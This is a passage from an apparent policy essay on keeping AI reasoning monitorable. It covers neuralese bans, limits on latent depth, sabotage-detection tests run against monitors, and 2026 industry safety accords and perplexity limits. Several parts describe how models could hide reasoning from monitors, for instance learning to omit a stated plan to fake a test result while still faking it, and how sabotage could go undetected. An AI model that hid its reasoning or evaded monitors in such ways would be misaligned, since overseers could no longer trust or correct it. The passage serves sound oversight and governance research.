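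Nobody knows how much less competitive the restriction will make a model. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the policy report's authors, calls for more research on the efficiency gains from "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in vectors instead of words, because those gains determine whether coordination is feasible. After working on the project, the same author was less sure that policies to preserve readable reasoning were clearly beneficial, and thinks they could backfire. That might happen if, for example, people kept trusting the text after it had stopped reflecting what the model was doing.

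Part of the rule can be a numerical limit on how many layers in a row information passes through without becoming a word. For an ordinary 40-layer transformer the number is 40, but for the same model with 100 latent steps it is about 4,000. An inspector could calculate this from the model's design without interpreting any vectors. A participant in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* similarly argues that a ban on architectures with unlimited depth of this kind is feasible because they can be precisely defined.

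A ban on unlimited depth would still allow very deep models. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing each word, so 40 layers looped ten times perform 400 layer computations in sequence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). A useful rule would therefore need to set a numerical limit on depth, and developers whose models already exceeded it would object.

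Even a perfectly enforced limit on depth might protect less over time. Draganover's post also collects evidence that models with lower predictive loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. If that pattern continues, models that predict better will need to write out less of their reasoning, even under the same depth limit.

### Ban the design or test the result?

The main proposal in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is that laboratories would agree to use a model internally, whatever its architecture, only if it fails a test of whether it can carry out sabotage undetected. The testers give the model an ordinary task and a secret side task of sabotage, while a monitor of similar ability watches for anything suspicious. They try hard to get the model's best performance, because the test is meant to measure what it could do, whatever it would choose to do. The monitor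 may use any interpretability technique that the laboratory uses in practice.

A developer could pass by keeping reasoning in words, by learning to read vectors, or by building a better monitor. A similar agreement might work for world models, with developers using a predictor only if a monitor can reliably catch plans that tamper with the camera. Each developer could decide whether human concepts are the most efficient way to meet that condition, so negotiators would not have to define what counts as a human concept.

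A reply in the same discussion objects that by the time anyone can run the test, many people have worked hard on the model and have strong incentives to release it. They will argue about whether the testers tried hard enough, or too hard, and will do so again with every model. Retraining from scratch is so expensive that developers will probably do a little extra training to "fix" the score instead. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour people already know to look for. The reply proposes combining the test with a ban on neuralese, decided before training starts.

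The proposal's author answers that getting a design withdrawn is easier once there is clear evidence against it. The reply's author doubts that the evidence will come in time. A new architecture might not make models much less readable at first, but might only make unspoken reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Noticing this could take several generations, and by then developers may depend on the design.

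This worry is stronger for concepts, because early experiments could easily miss a model's variables slowly drifting away from human ones. A rule on both design and results looks like the better choice for readable reasoning, but there isn't yet a design for concepts that anyone could sensibly require, so an agreement on concepts would have to rely on the test.

### Promises about readable reasoning

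In July 2025, researchers from several laboratories published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with endorsements from Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, John Schulman, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They presented readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety. They made a modest recommendation, quoted in TechRepublic's *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on how readable that reasoning is.

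OpenAI has made a firmer promise, which Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe as an "ongoing commitment", not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the written reasoning of its frontier models. This means not rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning. If training punished a model for writing "I'll fake the test result", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and fake the result anyway. The company also said it would report, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, how well its models can control what appears in their reasoning. So far they control it poorly, which is reassuring because a model with good control could hide things in its reasoning.

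In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended shared norms in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It said developers should publish evaluations of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning and, "all else equal", should prefer not to train that reasoning to look nice. That condition weakens the second norm a good deal, because a developer under pressure from a rival can usually find a reason to make an exception.

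Outsiders have found it hard to check what developers do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, covering how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much monitors benefit from reading the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. On September 10, 2026, Redwood Research asked companies for regular, externally verified reports on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or let agents communicate in vectors.

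None of these promises or requests would make a model's variables match human concepts. Redwood's request comes closest to addressing a model's internal workings, since it concerns what a network can pass along without putting it into words. The rest concern the text a model writes between the question and its answer.

### Slowing down in 2026

Other statements from 2026 show how much disadvantage developers will accept for safety in general. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic was easing its safety restrictions to avoid slowing development. The company dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of the game, it would accept a disadvantage unilaterally only when its rivals couldn't gain much as a result.

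Calls for joint restraint followed, including a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

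The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that putting the agreement into practice is harder. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report that companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. Such a body could in principle hold the definitions and run the tests that a concept restriction needs, though nothing suggests the companies had that in mind.

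On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Government officials and the companies met again on December 3 to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

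The accord covers what models do, such as whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways, but not their representations. It might still help indirectly, because an auditor who already works inside a company could one day check a concept layer, which no outsider could do from published information.

*A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports the clearest case of a company accepting a competitive setback. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News is a minor outlet, so the details should be treated with some caution. If computation grows fivefold a year, a restriction that multiplied the compute needed by about 1.2 would also cause a six-week delay. The actual setback was probably smaller, since Amodei acknowledged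 that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time.

So at least one leading developer will accept a delay of that size without a binding agreement. That is encouraging if a concept restriction turns out to be a small handicap. But the delay is much smaller than the handicap implied by the multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for sparse wiring, and a single delay is easier to accept than a handicap that applies to every model.

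### A limit on predictive loss

The year's most relevant proposal for world models came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of predictive loss. He proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

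Pachocki's limit would reduce the competitive disadvantage of restricting a model's concepts, although he didn't propose such a restriction. A rival who trains freely would otherwise keep its lead in prediction, but under the limit both developers end up at the same loss. The restricted developer needs k times as much computation to reach that loss and gets there later, by about seven months if k = 2.65, but the rival has to wait at the limit. The value of g would then shrink to the cost of the extra computation plus whatever the rival can earn during its head start.

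This fails if the permitted concepts leave out so much that the restricted model can never reach the limit. Models with equal average loss could also perform differently on rare, difficult problems. But the milestone could encourage developers to adopt the restriction. If each developer could move past the limit once people understood *its own* models, using readable concepts would help it get ahead. Pachocki's wording refers to the whole field's ability, so the rule would have to change to create that incentive.

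The measurement needs work first, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would seem to have passed that range while the first was well short of it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

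Developers would also have to agree on the test data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which rivals can't inspect. Loss also misses a lot of progress. One weakness Pachocki lists, according to Mint's *Explained*, is that written reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

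Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed. However, draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss figures for their models, which an agreement of this kind would need.

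### Making readability pay

Customers might cover the cost of the restriction. If they pay s more for a model they can understand, dropping the restriction changes a developer's earnings by g − 1 − s. With g = 2, a premium of more than 1 makes keeping the restriction more profitable, even without an agreement between rivals.

Some customers have good reasons to pay for a model that uses human concepts. US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, so a lender whose model can't supply them has a legal problem. Power grid operators may value a model whose assumptions engineers can check. Guide Labs already offers Steerling-8B as a product. But people who wanted to win at chess didn't pay extra to keep Stockfish's readable formula, and many buyers care only whether the software works.

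Customers also pay for qualities they can observe. A bank needs explanations that satisfy its regulator, and a reporter that has learned to say what people find convincing might satisfy both the bank and the regulator. Developers could then earn as much from a model that only sounds comprehensible as from one whose concepts are each tied to its predictions, even though the second is more expensive to build.

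Regulation could set a stricter standard. Suppose a country worth 2 of each developer's 5 admits only models that pass an independent test. A developer that drops the restriction loses 2 there, more than the net gain of 1 it would otherwise make with g = 2. A single large market might therefore be enough to keep developers from dropping the restriction. But a developer could train a readable model for that country and an unrestricted one for everyone else, and would do so if the second training run cost less than the sales it saved.

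A law also avoids the antitrust risk of a private pact. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law unless a government authorises the agreement, whereas a statute binds them all openly. According to UA.News, Amodei now argues that only law can ensure widespread compliance. The politics are uncertain. Do Rosario reports that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could bring new efforts at regulation, which would clash with President Trump's opposition to broad restrictions.

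Customers and sales rules can't influence a model that its developer never sells. A company can keep its best predictor for its own research, where the advantage of alien concepts may be greatest. Amodei's November principles would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, so a law based on them would cover these models. It would still have to specify what an assessor should look for inside them.
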